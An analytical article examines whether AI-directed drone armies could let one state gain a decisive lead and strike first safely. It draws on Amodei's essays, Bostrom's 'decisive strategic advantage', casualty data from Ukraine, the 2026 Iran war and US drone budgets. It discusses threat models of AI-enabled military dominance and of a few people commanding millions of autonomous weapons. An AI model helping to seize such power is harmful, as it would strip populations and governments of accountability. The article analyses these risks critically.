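# AI-directed drone armies: whether drones could build drones, what being first would be worth, and whether a state could safely strike first

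## The scenario and the four claims it rests on

A "drone army" is a hypothetical force of millions of armed drones that artificial intelligence (AI) directs at every level, from the single machine to the whole campaign. Armed drones are already in use, above all in Ukraine and the Middle East, and AI helps guide some of them to their targets. But nobody yet has an AI that commands them in very large numbers, or factories that build them with almost no human labour. Heads of AI companies, researchers and defence analysts discuss this combination because the first state to achieve it might gain a lead that its rivals could not close, and might then consider attacking them while they were weak.

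The best-known description comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he pictured a "swarm of millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". Powerful AI would control the drones locally, and an even more powerful AI would coordinate them across the world. He thought this army could defeat any military and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around. He also expects AI research to make one country's drones far better than another's, speed up their manufacture and harden them against electronic attack.

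In the essay, "powerful AI" means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. This is a higher bar than the more common term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI able to do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. Amodei thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further. His drone army presupposes it, so the successes and failures of today's drones aren't enough to confirm or refute his scenario.

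The figure of 10 million drones came a month later, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. That day, in the interview printed in CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei asked his listeners to imagine 10 million drones commanded by one person or a handful of people. A week later, Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) carried much the same remark without naming the occasion. Amodei offered the number as a supposition, with no calculation behind it, to make a point about accountability. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and if there are no soldiers, somebody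 else has to be able to refuse.

Amodei does not oppose such weapons, and Nonzero, a newsletter, counted the belief that he does among the myths about him. In the January essay he wants democracies to have the tools to defeat autocracies, though "carefully and within limits", because he sees a risk that a government turns the weapons on its own people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, he added that a court or a legal review panel might hold an off switch, that the law should ban domestic use, and that a coalition of democracies should produce enough AI-powered drones for its common defence. He hopes such a coalition will be predominant, so that it can defend itself and contain autocracies. He does not argue for a surprise attack on a rival, which would go a step further.

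He also has an interest in the matter. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, and critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse the company of exaggerating dangers to win regulation that would hurt its competitors. The premises therefore need support from people other than Amodei, although his interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

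### Drones, swarms and autonomous weapons

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* describes drones used in current wars in the air, on land and at sea. Aerial drones range from quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars to Iran's Shahed-136, a triangular fibreglass aircraft that costs about $35,000. Ukraine has land drones that resemble small tractors, some with machine guns, and has used sea drones the size of a jet ski to sink or damage warships.

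A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group rather than each drone. A thousand drones that each have their own pilot are not a swarm.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Swarming and autonomy are separate properties. A swarm might fly itself to an area and find targets but wait for a person to approve each attack, while a single loitering munition that searches for radar signals and dives on their source is autonomous.

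Human control over weapons comes in degrees, which the debate often fails to distinguish. At one end, a person approves every attack, as when a pilot steers a small attack drone into a vehicle. Further along, the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some ships' guns work this way against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. At the far end, nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene in time. The last two arrangements both meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but Amodei uses "fully autonomous" to mean weapons that fire with no human involvement. According to Nonzero, a Pentagon official said during the dispute with Anthropic that the department's regulations already forbid leaving out human judgment entirely. The main regulation, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment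 over the use of force" but does not specify what level is appropriate.

Suppose that in a given hour, one in a hundred of 10 million drones finds something to attack. An officer who spends thirty seconds on each decision can make 120 an hour, so handling all 100,000 would take more than 800 officers doing nothing else. A large military could find that many, but one leader with a handful of aides could not approve the attacks one by one. In practice, then, the 10-million-drone scenario involves weapons that choose their own targets.

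### Being first and striking first

First-mover advantage is the gain from having a capability before rivals do. The United States had this advantage with the atomic bomb from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and it did not use the bomb against the Soviet Union in that time.

First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before being attacked, and it can exist between two sides that have exactly the same weapons. Parked aircraft, for example, can create this advantage. Qubit's *A szemünk láttára forgatják fel a drónok a modern hadviselést* (2026) relays a warning from the military blog The War Zone about the F-22 fighters at Langley air base in Virginia, where unidentified drones circled for 17 days in 2023. The F-22 is among the hardest fighters to beat in the air, but fairly simple drones could destroy dozens on the ground. Attacking first gains a great deal when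 both sides keep their best weapons in the open, but little when both have a secure second strike, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, regardless of which side invented the weapons.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". He argued that one project is more likely to gain such a lead if AI improves quickly. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, the front-runner will probably finish before anyone else has started, whereas if this takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom treated whether someone would use the advantage as a separate question from whether they would have it, and the American nuclear monopoly was one of his cases.

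Attacks on a rival that has not yet attacked divide in a similar way. A preventive attack aims to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. In June 2025 American bombers dropped fourteen bunker-busting bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites to delay a weapon that Iran might one day have built. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was really about to attack.

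A strike by the leader in a drone race would be preventive. Its weaker rivals have no reason to start a war they would lose, but the leader fears that they will catch up. Accounts of the scenario tend to omit that a permanent lead would give the leader no reason to hurry. It has a motive to strike only if its lead is large enough to win a war but could still disappear. The rivals can follow this reasoning too, and if they come to expect a strike, an attack of their own would be pre-emptive.

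### Four claims

The argument from cheap drones to a successful first strike needs four separate things to be true:

1. AI can direct very large numbers of drones in war.
2. Automated factories can multiply those drones without human labour.
3. An early lead becomes decisive.
4. The leader could then strike without ruinous retaliation, although it cannot see what AI its rivals hold.

If someone gave each claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent. An AI good enough to command 10 million drones would probably also be good at designing factories, so the claims are not independent, and multiplying four stand-alone estimates would give too low a figure. Any one of the claims could still be false while the others were true.

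The first claim is that AI could command the drones. In Ukraine, each drone usually has its own pilot. Achi (a pseudonym) of Ark Robotics, whose machines more than 20 Ukrainian brigades use, says in Magyar Hírlap's *A háború jövője egyetlen katona kezében lesz* (2025) that this cannot last, because a country can increase its output of drones much faster than its supply of pilots. According to the same article, Sweden wants technology that lets one soldier direct up to 100 drones. At that ratio 10 million drones would still take 100,000 soldiers, so even the Swedish goal falls far short of Amodei's picture. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed case of a large, fully autonomous swarm operating without significant human supervision. Noahpinion's 2026 blog post *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* calls AI that coordinates large numbers of drones the one missing piece, and predicts it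 "very soon". Amodei told CBS News that today's AI is nowhere near reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. If it never becomes reliable enough, a state could own far more drones than its trained operators can use at once. Combat records and field trials are better evidence of reliability than a demonstration on a quiet test range, which shows little about how AI would handle jamming, smoke and an enemy who adapts.

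In his June essay, Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million AI geniuses in a data centre, with 10 million assigned to drone manufacture. They could redesign the drone and the production line, but they would need robots or people to do the physical work. He expects powerful AI to control existing robots and speed up the development of new ones, but he does not claim that drone factories will run without people. The scenario examined here adds that claim. How fast a drone army could grow depends on the doubling time, which is the time a stock such as robots or factory output takes to double. Going from 10,000 drones to 10 million takes about ten doublings, or ten years at one doubling a year and ten months at one a month. If full automation is slow, even an AI that commands brilliantly might have only the drones that human workers, ordinary suppliers and a defence budget can provide.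 The relevant evidence is in order books, factory output and models of economic growth rather than battlefield footage.

Amodei argues that an early lead could be decisive. In his view, each generation of AI helps to design the next, so the leader improves faster than its followers and the gap may widen. Defences against drones, cyberattacks and the other threats exist, but he thinks they will work only for a state with comparable AI, which a follower would lack. In the June essay he compares a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

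Political leaders seem to find this sort of reasoning natural. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than demonstrates that a marginal lead in AI models would bring military domination, and asks where manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics fit in. A pseudonymous military writer, Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), makes a related complaint in *The Drone and AI Delusion*, that defence technologists in general mistake "tactical disruption for strategic transformation".

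Bauschard asks whether a lead in models turns into a lead in weapons. That depends heavily on how fast factories can increase the number of drones. A six-month head start gives the leader about 1.4 times as many drones as its rival if the number doubles every year, and 64 times as many if it doubles every month. Even a large advantage in numbers decides a war only if the defender has no cheap way to counter the drones. Two states might master AI command and automated production a few months apart and still end in a stalemate. Analysts can use combat models and war games to test how much a given advantage in numbers is worth.

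A state could have far better drones than its enemy and still lose its cities to a few surviving nuclear missiles. Amodei takes up this objection in the January essay and is "not totally sure" that nuclear deterrence would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches. He adds that an attacker might risk a drone invasion, since nobody knows whether a government would answer one with nuclear weapons. He concedes that none of this may be feasible, and he presents it as a reason not to rely on deterrence alone. That is a much weaker claim than saying a leader could count on deterrence failing.

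One attack gives the worry some substance. Qubit reports that in June 2025 Ukraine used drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack air bases deep inside the country, and that by Ukrainian accounts the attack damaged or destroyed 40 aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But bombers on a runway are the easiest part of a nuclear force to find, far easier than a submarine at sea.

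The attacker would also have to judge its rivals' AI holdings, meaning their chips, data centres, trained models, methods and deployed systems. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a trained model is easier to hide because it is a file, and a better training method may exist only in a few people's heads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges how hard it would be to verify that authoritarian governments were keeping to an agreed slowdown. A state planning an attack would face the same difficulty without inspectors, and it would have to be right about every rival. Game theory can be used to work out how sure the attacker would need to be, and the history of preventive attacks shows how often governments have misjudged what the other side had.

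## The record of current wars: what drones and swarms have done

Wars since 2022 have produced plenty of evidence about drones flown by people, but much less about drones controlled by software. Most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones along the front. These are small craft that a pilot steers by watching video from an on-board camera. Both armies also send larger drones against targets hundreds of kilometres behind the front.

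### How many casualties drones cause

Published estimates of drones' share of casualties range from about 70 to 96 per cent. The highest comes from President Volodymyr Zelensky, who said that drones killed or severely wounded 33,988 Russian soldiers in March 2026, while artillery and other weapons accounted for 1,363 (Kyiv Post, *Ukraine Inflicted Over 35,000 Russian Casualties in March, Zelensky Says*).

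His numbers come from a bonus scheme. Ukrainian units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, according to the Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Army of Drones eliminates over 35,000 occupiers in March* (2026) reports that the March total includes only casualties that officials confirmed on video. An FPV drone films its own attack, but a gun crew firing over the horizon usually films nothing, and Semafor notes that artillery casualties are largely invisible to analysts. The count therefore probably includes most of the casualties caused by drones but misses many of those caused by artillery.

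For September 2026 the Kyiv Independent used a different total. It divided the 32,739 casualties that the defence ministry attributed to drones by the General Staff's estimate of all Russian losses that month, 46,230, which gives about 70 per cent. The share was lower than in March because the newspaper divided by a much larger total. The monthly count of drone casualties had fallen by less than 4 per cent.

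The General Staff's totals are also questionable. RazomUA's *March could be the bloodiest month for the Russian army in 2026* (2026) uses them to put Russian losses at about 29,000 for the first 28 days of March, or a little over 32,000 for the whole month. The defence ministry attributes more losses than that to drones alone, which would make the drones' share about 106 per cent. The two offices may define a serious wound differently or count with different delays. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because Moscow publishes no comprehensive casualty data.

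Two other estimates of drones' share of casualties fall between 70 and 80 per cent. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, gave that range in January 2026 for the dead and injured on both sides. In Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026), Oleksiy Melnyk, a former Ukrainian defence official now at the Razumkov Center in Kyiv, gave the same range for Russian casualties. Latvia supports Ukraine, but its analysts have less reason than Kyiv to overstate the drones' effect, and 70 to 80 per cent is probably the best estimate available. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, cites "over 90 per cent" in *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026), but that is the drones' share of all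 hits, including those on vehicles, depots and other drones.

Even the low end is remarkable for a weapon that hardly featured in the first months of the war. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank commander said that tank battles have become almost impossible. The zone in which drones can find and kill whatever moves now reaches about 20 kilometres. But nearly all of this still depends on people. In Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them* (2026), Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that "for one pilot to make a kill, a whole machine must work behind him", and that each strike requires surveillance, electronic warfare and analysis.

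### What the software does

Software has mostly taken over the last stretch of the flight. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and confirms it. The guidance software then keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it.

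A drone's radio link is most likely to fail on the last stretch of its flight to the target. Jammers near a valuable target drown out the signal, and hills or buildings can block it. Even a good link may have a delay of two or three seconds, which makes a moving vehicle very hard to hit. Software on board the drone can guide it through this stretch without a link.

Last-stretch guidance doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. DroneXL (2026) reports that this guidance had become standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet by October 2025, with modules selling for around $70, and that a person still picks every target. Ukraine also deliberately has people choose the targets of its long-range drones, which spend hours over civilian areas. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's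 National Guard calls the present state "task-level autonomy". But if jamming cuts the link after the pilot has confirmed a tank as the target, nobody can call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside it.

CSIS claims that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If the gain is real, the average number of drones needed for one hit falls from eight or nine (at a 12 per cent success rate) to fewer than two (at 75 per cent), which agrees with the savings CSIS reports.

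The claim rests on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who sell the technology, and the figures are not entirely consistent. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is right only for a pilot who starts at about 20 per cent. Highly skilled pilots told its researchers that they already succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so their gain would be nearer twofold. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, claims two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent more cost, but Defence Matters notes that nobody has published independent test data. "Hit" is also a loose term, since the guidance will usually get a drone to a tank but not to the tank's weakest point. The modules probably help, given how they get around jamming, but the size of the improvement is much less certain.

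The word "unmanned" can also mislead. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, without infantry, to attack and destroy Russian positions. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but people operated the machines by remote control.

### Drones that coordinate with one another

Russia often sends hundreds of Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in one night. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian military website Militarnyi, classes a hundred drones flying preprogrammed routes as a large salvo rather than a swarm. Drones in a swarm exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. There is no public evidence that Shaheds do this, though news reports often call their raids swarms.

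Ukraine has used small groups of drones that make some attack decisions themselves. The best account is a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, carried by To Vima, on software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a trench. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the software on the drones then determines when to release the bombs and which drone should release them. A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the system more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had used as many as eight. Swarmer had tested it with 25.

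It isn't clear whether this counts as an autonomous weapon. Swarmer says a person ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. On the officer's account, the operator may give that command before the drones have found anything, in which case the software selects the target within a zone. If the operator looks at the trench before approving, a person selects the target. Both descriptions could fit either arrangement.

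Later claims go somewhat higher. Swarmer says real deployments have involved more than 10 drones and that it is aiming for 100, according to UNITED24 Media. It has also told investors that drones running its software have flown over 100,000 combat missions, according to Renaissance Capital, but that figure doesn't show how many drones flew together. There are few other cases. Israel's military told local media that it had used a swarm in Gaza in 2021, and it doesn't appear to have talked about swarming since.

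The trench mission takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator), and without the software it would take nine. That reduction helps an army short of soldiers a great deal, but the mission uses three drones, so it still needs one person per drone. At that ratio, an army of 10 million drones would need 10 million people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, describes a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, in which a single pilot controls a raid by five bomber drones. Ten million drones would then need two million pilots.

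Ukraine is now trying to expand a system that has a similar limit. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, describes how one operator marks an area on a map and the software plots routes for a group of cargo drones, which fly there without satellite navigation. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The operator still takes over by hand for the final minutes of a mission. If that takes three minutes per drone, one person can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are in the air.

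Communication is one obstacle to running more drones with the same software. Three drones form three possible pairs, 25 form 300, and 10 million form about 50 trillion, which is too many for every drone to communicate with every other. Swarmer had this problem on a small scale when its drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network.

A drone army wouldn't have to work that way, however. With the two levels of AI that Amodei imagines, it could consist of a million groups of ten. Ukraine has something like these groups, according to the company, but nothing like the higher-level AI. Militarnyi judges that neither side has yet achieved real swarm warfare at scale.

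### Operation Spider's Web

The drone attack with the greatest strategic effect so far was Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Lorries carried 117 FPV drones close to the bases, thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian territory. The drones did not coordinate with one another, so they were not a swarm. Zelensky said that evening that the operation had involved as many operators as drones.

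Accounts of the damage differ by a factor of two or more. Ukraine's figure was about 40 aircraft, but American officials told reporters the same week that the drones had hit as many as 20 and destroyed about 10 of them. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two of the bases, and said its forces had repelled the attacks on the others.

The gap is partly a matter of definition, since a bomber with a few holes in its wing counts as damaged but may fly again within weeks. Satellite pictures also show burnt-out wrecks much more clearly than holes, and each government had an obvious reason to skew its count. Even 10 aircraft is a very good return on 117 cheap drones, particularly because Russia no longer makes several of its bomber types.

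People did the difficult part of the operation. Militarnyi reports that preparation took eighteen months and credits the result to the choice of targets, logistics, deception and timing. A very capable AI might have planned the operation faster, but someone would still have had to get the drones across the border and into position without being caught.

The method also depended on the Russians not expecting it. Once they knew to look for drones in lorries and to protect parked aircraft, a second attempt would have been much harder. An attacker in the drone-army scenario might get one surprise of this kind. Spider's Web is good evidence that a surprise attack can do great damage to an unprepared target, but we can learn little from it about whether the attacker could keep doing such damage after the first day.

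### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran, the weaker side, responded with missiles and waves of cheap Shahed drones. It struck all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of Arab Gulf states, according to ORF Middle East.

Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* (2026) reports that Gulf forces intercepted the vast majority of Iran's drones. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), which covers the first week of the campaign, found that Iran used them more to disrupt infrastructure and make the defenders use up expensive interceptors than to cause direct military damage.

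That second aim had some success. The Council on Foreign Relations compares a $35,000 Shahed with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile that costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much. Even the Coyote, a much cheaper interceptor, costs $125,000 a shot. But a $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a refinery. The supply of missiles is the more serious limit, because a Patriot takes far longer to build than a Shahed. American media reported possible shortages within two days. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Dara Massicot pointed out that the defence also required near-constant air patrols and used ground-based systems that were needed against Iran's missiles.

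Much of this expense may have been avoidable. Ukraine had spent years developing cheap defences against the same type of drone, but neither the Gulf states nor the American forces in the region had copied them. The Cipher Brief puts Ukraine's interception rate at close to 90 per cent. BISI's *The Shahed model* reports that by the end of March, Ukraine had signed ten-year defence agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to export its systems. A country with plenty of cheap interceptors would be a much harder target for a drone army than the Gulf was in March.

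BISI also reports that after American and Israeli forces had hit more than 6,000 targets in Iran, Iran still had drones and could make more. It had probably dispersed its production and moved it underground beforehand. So two of the world's most capable air forces, attacking first, had not eliminated a fairly simple drone industry in the opening weeks. An AI-directed force might be better at finding workshops, but it would be looking for a rival's entire arsenal, not just one type of drone.

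Cheap designs also spread quickly. The United States copied the Shahed, and its version, LUCAS, has already been used in combat in Iran, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026). CSIS found that each side in Ukraine can copy the other's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer to copy. If that holds more widely, a lasting lead in drones would have to come from the AI or the factories, because the airframe would add very little to it.

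### Adaptation, weather and stalemate

Results from these wars go out of date fast. A Ukrainian government adviser told CBS that manufacturers can send a new drone to the front, get complaints and deliver an improved version within a week, Semafor reports. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a cat-and-mouse game over radio frequencies, in which operators exploit openings that last only moments. Jamming still works on a large scale. Ukrainian electronic warfare units reportedly disrupted more than 20,000 Russian drone missions during one counteroffensive in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Look, no humans involved!* (2026). These units also jam their own side's drones by accident, the then commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS.

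AI avoids some of these problems but adds others. Harsh weather can make sensors malfunction, and the software has trouble following fast or camouflaged targets. CSIS says that target-recognition models need constant retraining on fresh combat data as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. A state that stockpiled 10 million drones over years of peace would have no such data. Once a war began, it could send new software to all of them overnight, an advantage over having to retrain a million pilots, but it couldn't replace their radios and cameras that way.

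Mass use of drones has not brought anyone a quick victory either. The Latvian intelligence service thinks drones make the fighting more dynamic locally but reduce the chance of a strategic breakthrough. Russia responded to drones by sending soldiers forward in small groups, and took 31 to 34 per cent more territory in 2025 than in 2024, Euromaidan Press reports. Ukraine then learned to counter the small groups, and the Russian advance largely stalled in 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent (2026). Brovdi claims his drones have been putting Russian soldiers out of action faster than Moscow can recruit them, but even he doesn't expect the war to end soon.

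Russia and Ukraine both have huge numbers of drones of similar quality. Believers in the drone army can fairly argue that a stalemate between equals is no guide to a war in which only one side has AI command and automated factories, a combination no country has yet fought with. Iran's war was lopsided, but the weaker side had the drones, and they flew along fixed routes.

No one has tested AI in command of a whole force either. Such a system would have to decide where to attack and where to hold back, move drones and batteries between fronts, detect enemy deception, and judge when to stop. In Ukraine, officers still make those decisions, using a shared digital map of the battlefield and AI that helps them sort through drone footage.

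## Budgets, orders and factories: what the major powers are building

If a drone army needed only large numbers of drones, one could exist soon. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. But Ukraine sends out about 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year, so it probably uses up most of what it builds. At that rate, a stock of 10 million would last about three years. Both countries are supplying a war, and no state is publicly known to hold a reserve of millions.

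Claims about future drone stocks need some care because a government may request money that the legislature doesn't approve, and approved money may not lead to signed orders or delivered drones. American requests have far exceeded approved money, orders and deliveries.

### American requests and American money

The Biden administration made the first large attempt in 2023 with the Replicator Initiative, which was supposed to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, Steckler reports. Most were Switchblades, a loitering munition that costs about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on Replicator told him that procedure was largely to blame. The initiative had no budget line, so it depended on the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services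 chose the aircraft, and then one office managed the Switchblade aircraft while another managed the munition it carries.

Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), started in late 2025 with $225 million. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. Less than a third of that would buy drones. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) breaks down a slightly smaller total of $53.6 billion: $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them, $13.5 billion for moving supplies under attack, and the rest for software that lets drones work together, staff and support systems.

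On 14 October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for a one-time investment of roughly $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous systems. Adding this to the $53.6 billion would probably count most of the money twice. Hegseth wanted the money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The $53.6 billion was already part of a $350 billion reconciliation request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Oliverio treats the two figures as separate, though she notes that it isn't clear from the budget documents whether they are the same money.

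By early December 2026 Congress had approved neither. The House left the $350 billion out of the defence policy bill it passed in July. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the reconciliation bill "is not going to happen", though a version with around $100 billion for defence might have better prospects, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Republicans had little time left, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Congress had not passed a regular 2027 defence budget either. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, as Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports. Under such laws agencies mostly keep the previous year's funding, which for DAWG was $225 million.

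The Senate Appropriations Committee's November bill, summarised in its *Defense, 2027*, would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for DAWG. That $3 billion is 13 times DAWG's first budget but only about a twentieth of the request. The bill was not yet law.

The senators objected to the method of funding as well as the amount. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they point out that almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the defence money in it. They also argue that companies invest in new production when they can expect steady orders. This seems right for drones, because a manufacturer that expects one huge order and then nothing has little reason to build a plant that takes several years to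 pay for itself.

The build-up could continue even if the reconciliation bill fails. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department would then have to decide how many of its most expensive weapons to give up for cheap autonomous ones, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). Giving up the expensive weapons would mean a fight with their manufacturers and with the members of Congress whose districts depend on them.

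### Orders, software and a new command

The Pentagon is ordering small attack drones through a programme called Drone Dominance, which uses about $1 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law. Companies enter their drones in a contest, military operators test them, and the winners get contracts. The first round was for 30,000 drones and the second for 60,000, with later rounds meant to bring the total to roughly 300,000 for $1.1 billion. The Army's December 2025 announcement gave the total as 340,000 drones for $1 billion. The average price would be about $3,700 per drone on the first set of figures and $2,900 on the Army's.

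At that price, the $16.9 billion in the 2027 request would buy around five million small drones, although some of it would presumably go on larger aircraft and boats. Hegseth talks of millions in the years to come, and an Army programme called SkyFoundry aims to make and buy millions within two or three years, but these are targets. Ukraine would use up the whole Drone Dominance order in little more than a month.

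Delivery figures are harder to find than order figures. The Army expected to receive tens of thousands of small drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Soldiers launch a separate type of small drone from aircraft and vehicles, and an Army officer confirmed a count of nearly 1,500 of these across 11 divisions, according to Defense Daily.

Armies also need a way to control all these drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered $100 million in prizes for software it calls an "orchestrator", which would turn a commander's plain-language instructions into tasks for a mixed fleet of drones from different makers. Current language models are probably good enough to understand the instructions. Getting different companies' drones to accept the same commands and stay in contact while an enemy jams them is harder. Steckler found that engineers in Ukraine spend hours making new AI software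 work on each type of drone.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, that would buy drones and organise their use in combat. He also set up a small team, Project Agincourt, to prepare the command, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The team plans to propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027 and have the command start work by 1 October, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

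The command needs legislation to get its full powers. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar command in June, before Hegseth did, as Novelly reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026). By December, support for it in the final defence policy bill looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If the legislation fails, the memo's plan is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

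Hegseth also told the services to create career paths for robotics specialists, which suggests he does not expect AI to run the force without them. The command he describes, which would help people buy and use drones faster, is much more modest than the army in Amodei's essay.

### China, Russia and Ukraine

China publishes a total for its defence budget but no figure for drones, so outsiders have to rely on what it chooses to show. At the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, it showed uncrewed combat aircraft, very large underwater drones and four-legged robots, along with lasers and microwave weapons to counter enemy drones. A parade is decent evidence of what a military wants, but it provides almost no evidence of how many machines exist or whether they work in combat.

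China has been demonstrating drone swarms since at least 2017, when the state-owned electronics company CETC flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. In 2020 CETC released video of a lorry with 48 launch tubes for attack drones. A large jet-powered drone called Jiu Tian, which is meant to release swarms of smaller ones in flight, first flew in December 2025. These were all demonstrations, with no enemy trying to jam the drones or shoot them down, and China has not fought a war in which it could test them.

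China's industrial position is much easier to measure. Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial market and more than 80 per cent of the world market, Steckler reports, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and for the rare earths used in motor magnets. Many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries or controllers. Beijing has already used this position. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, and the company had to ration batteries to one per drone.

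Military drones probably cost three or four times as much in the United States as in Ukraine. The Pentagon is paying around $3,000 for a type of weapon that usually costs less than $1,000 in Ukraine, though the designs may differ somewhat. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because military drones can't use Chinese components, but that can't be true of whole drones, though it may be true of some parts. A rich state can afford the higher price, but it would have far more trouble replacing the parts if they stopped arriving, because it would first need new mines, refineries and magnet plants.

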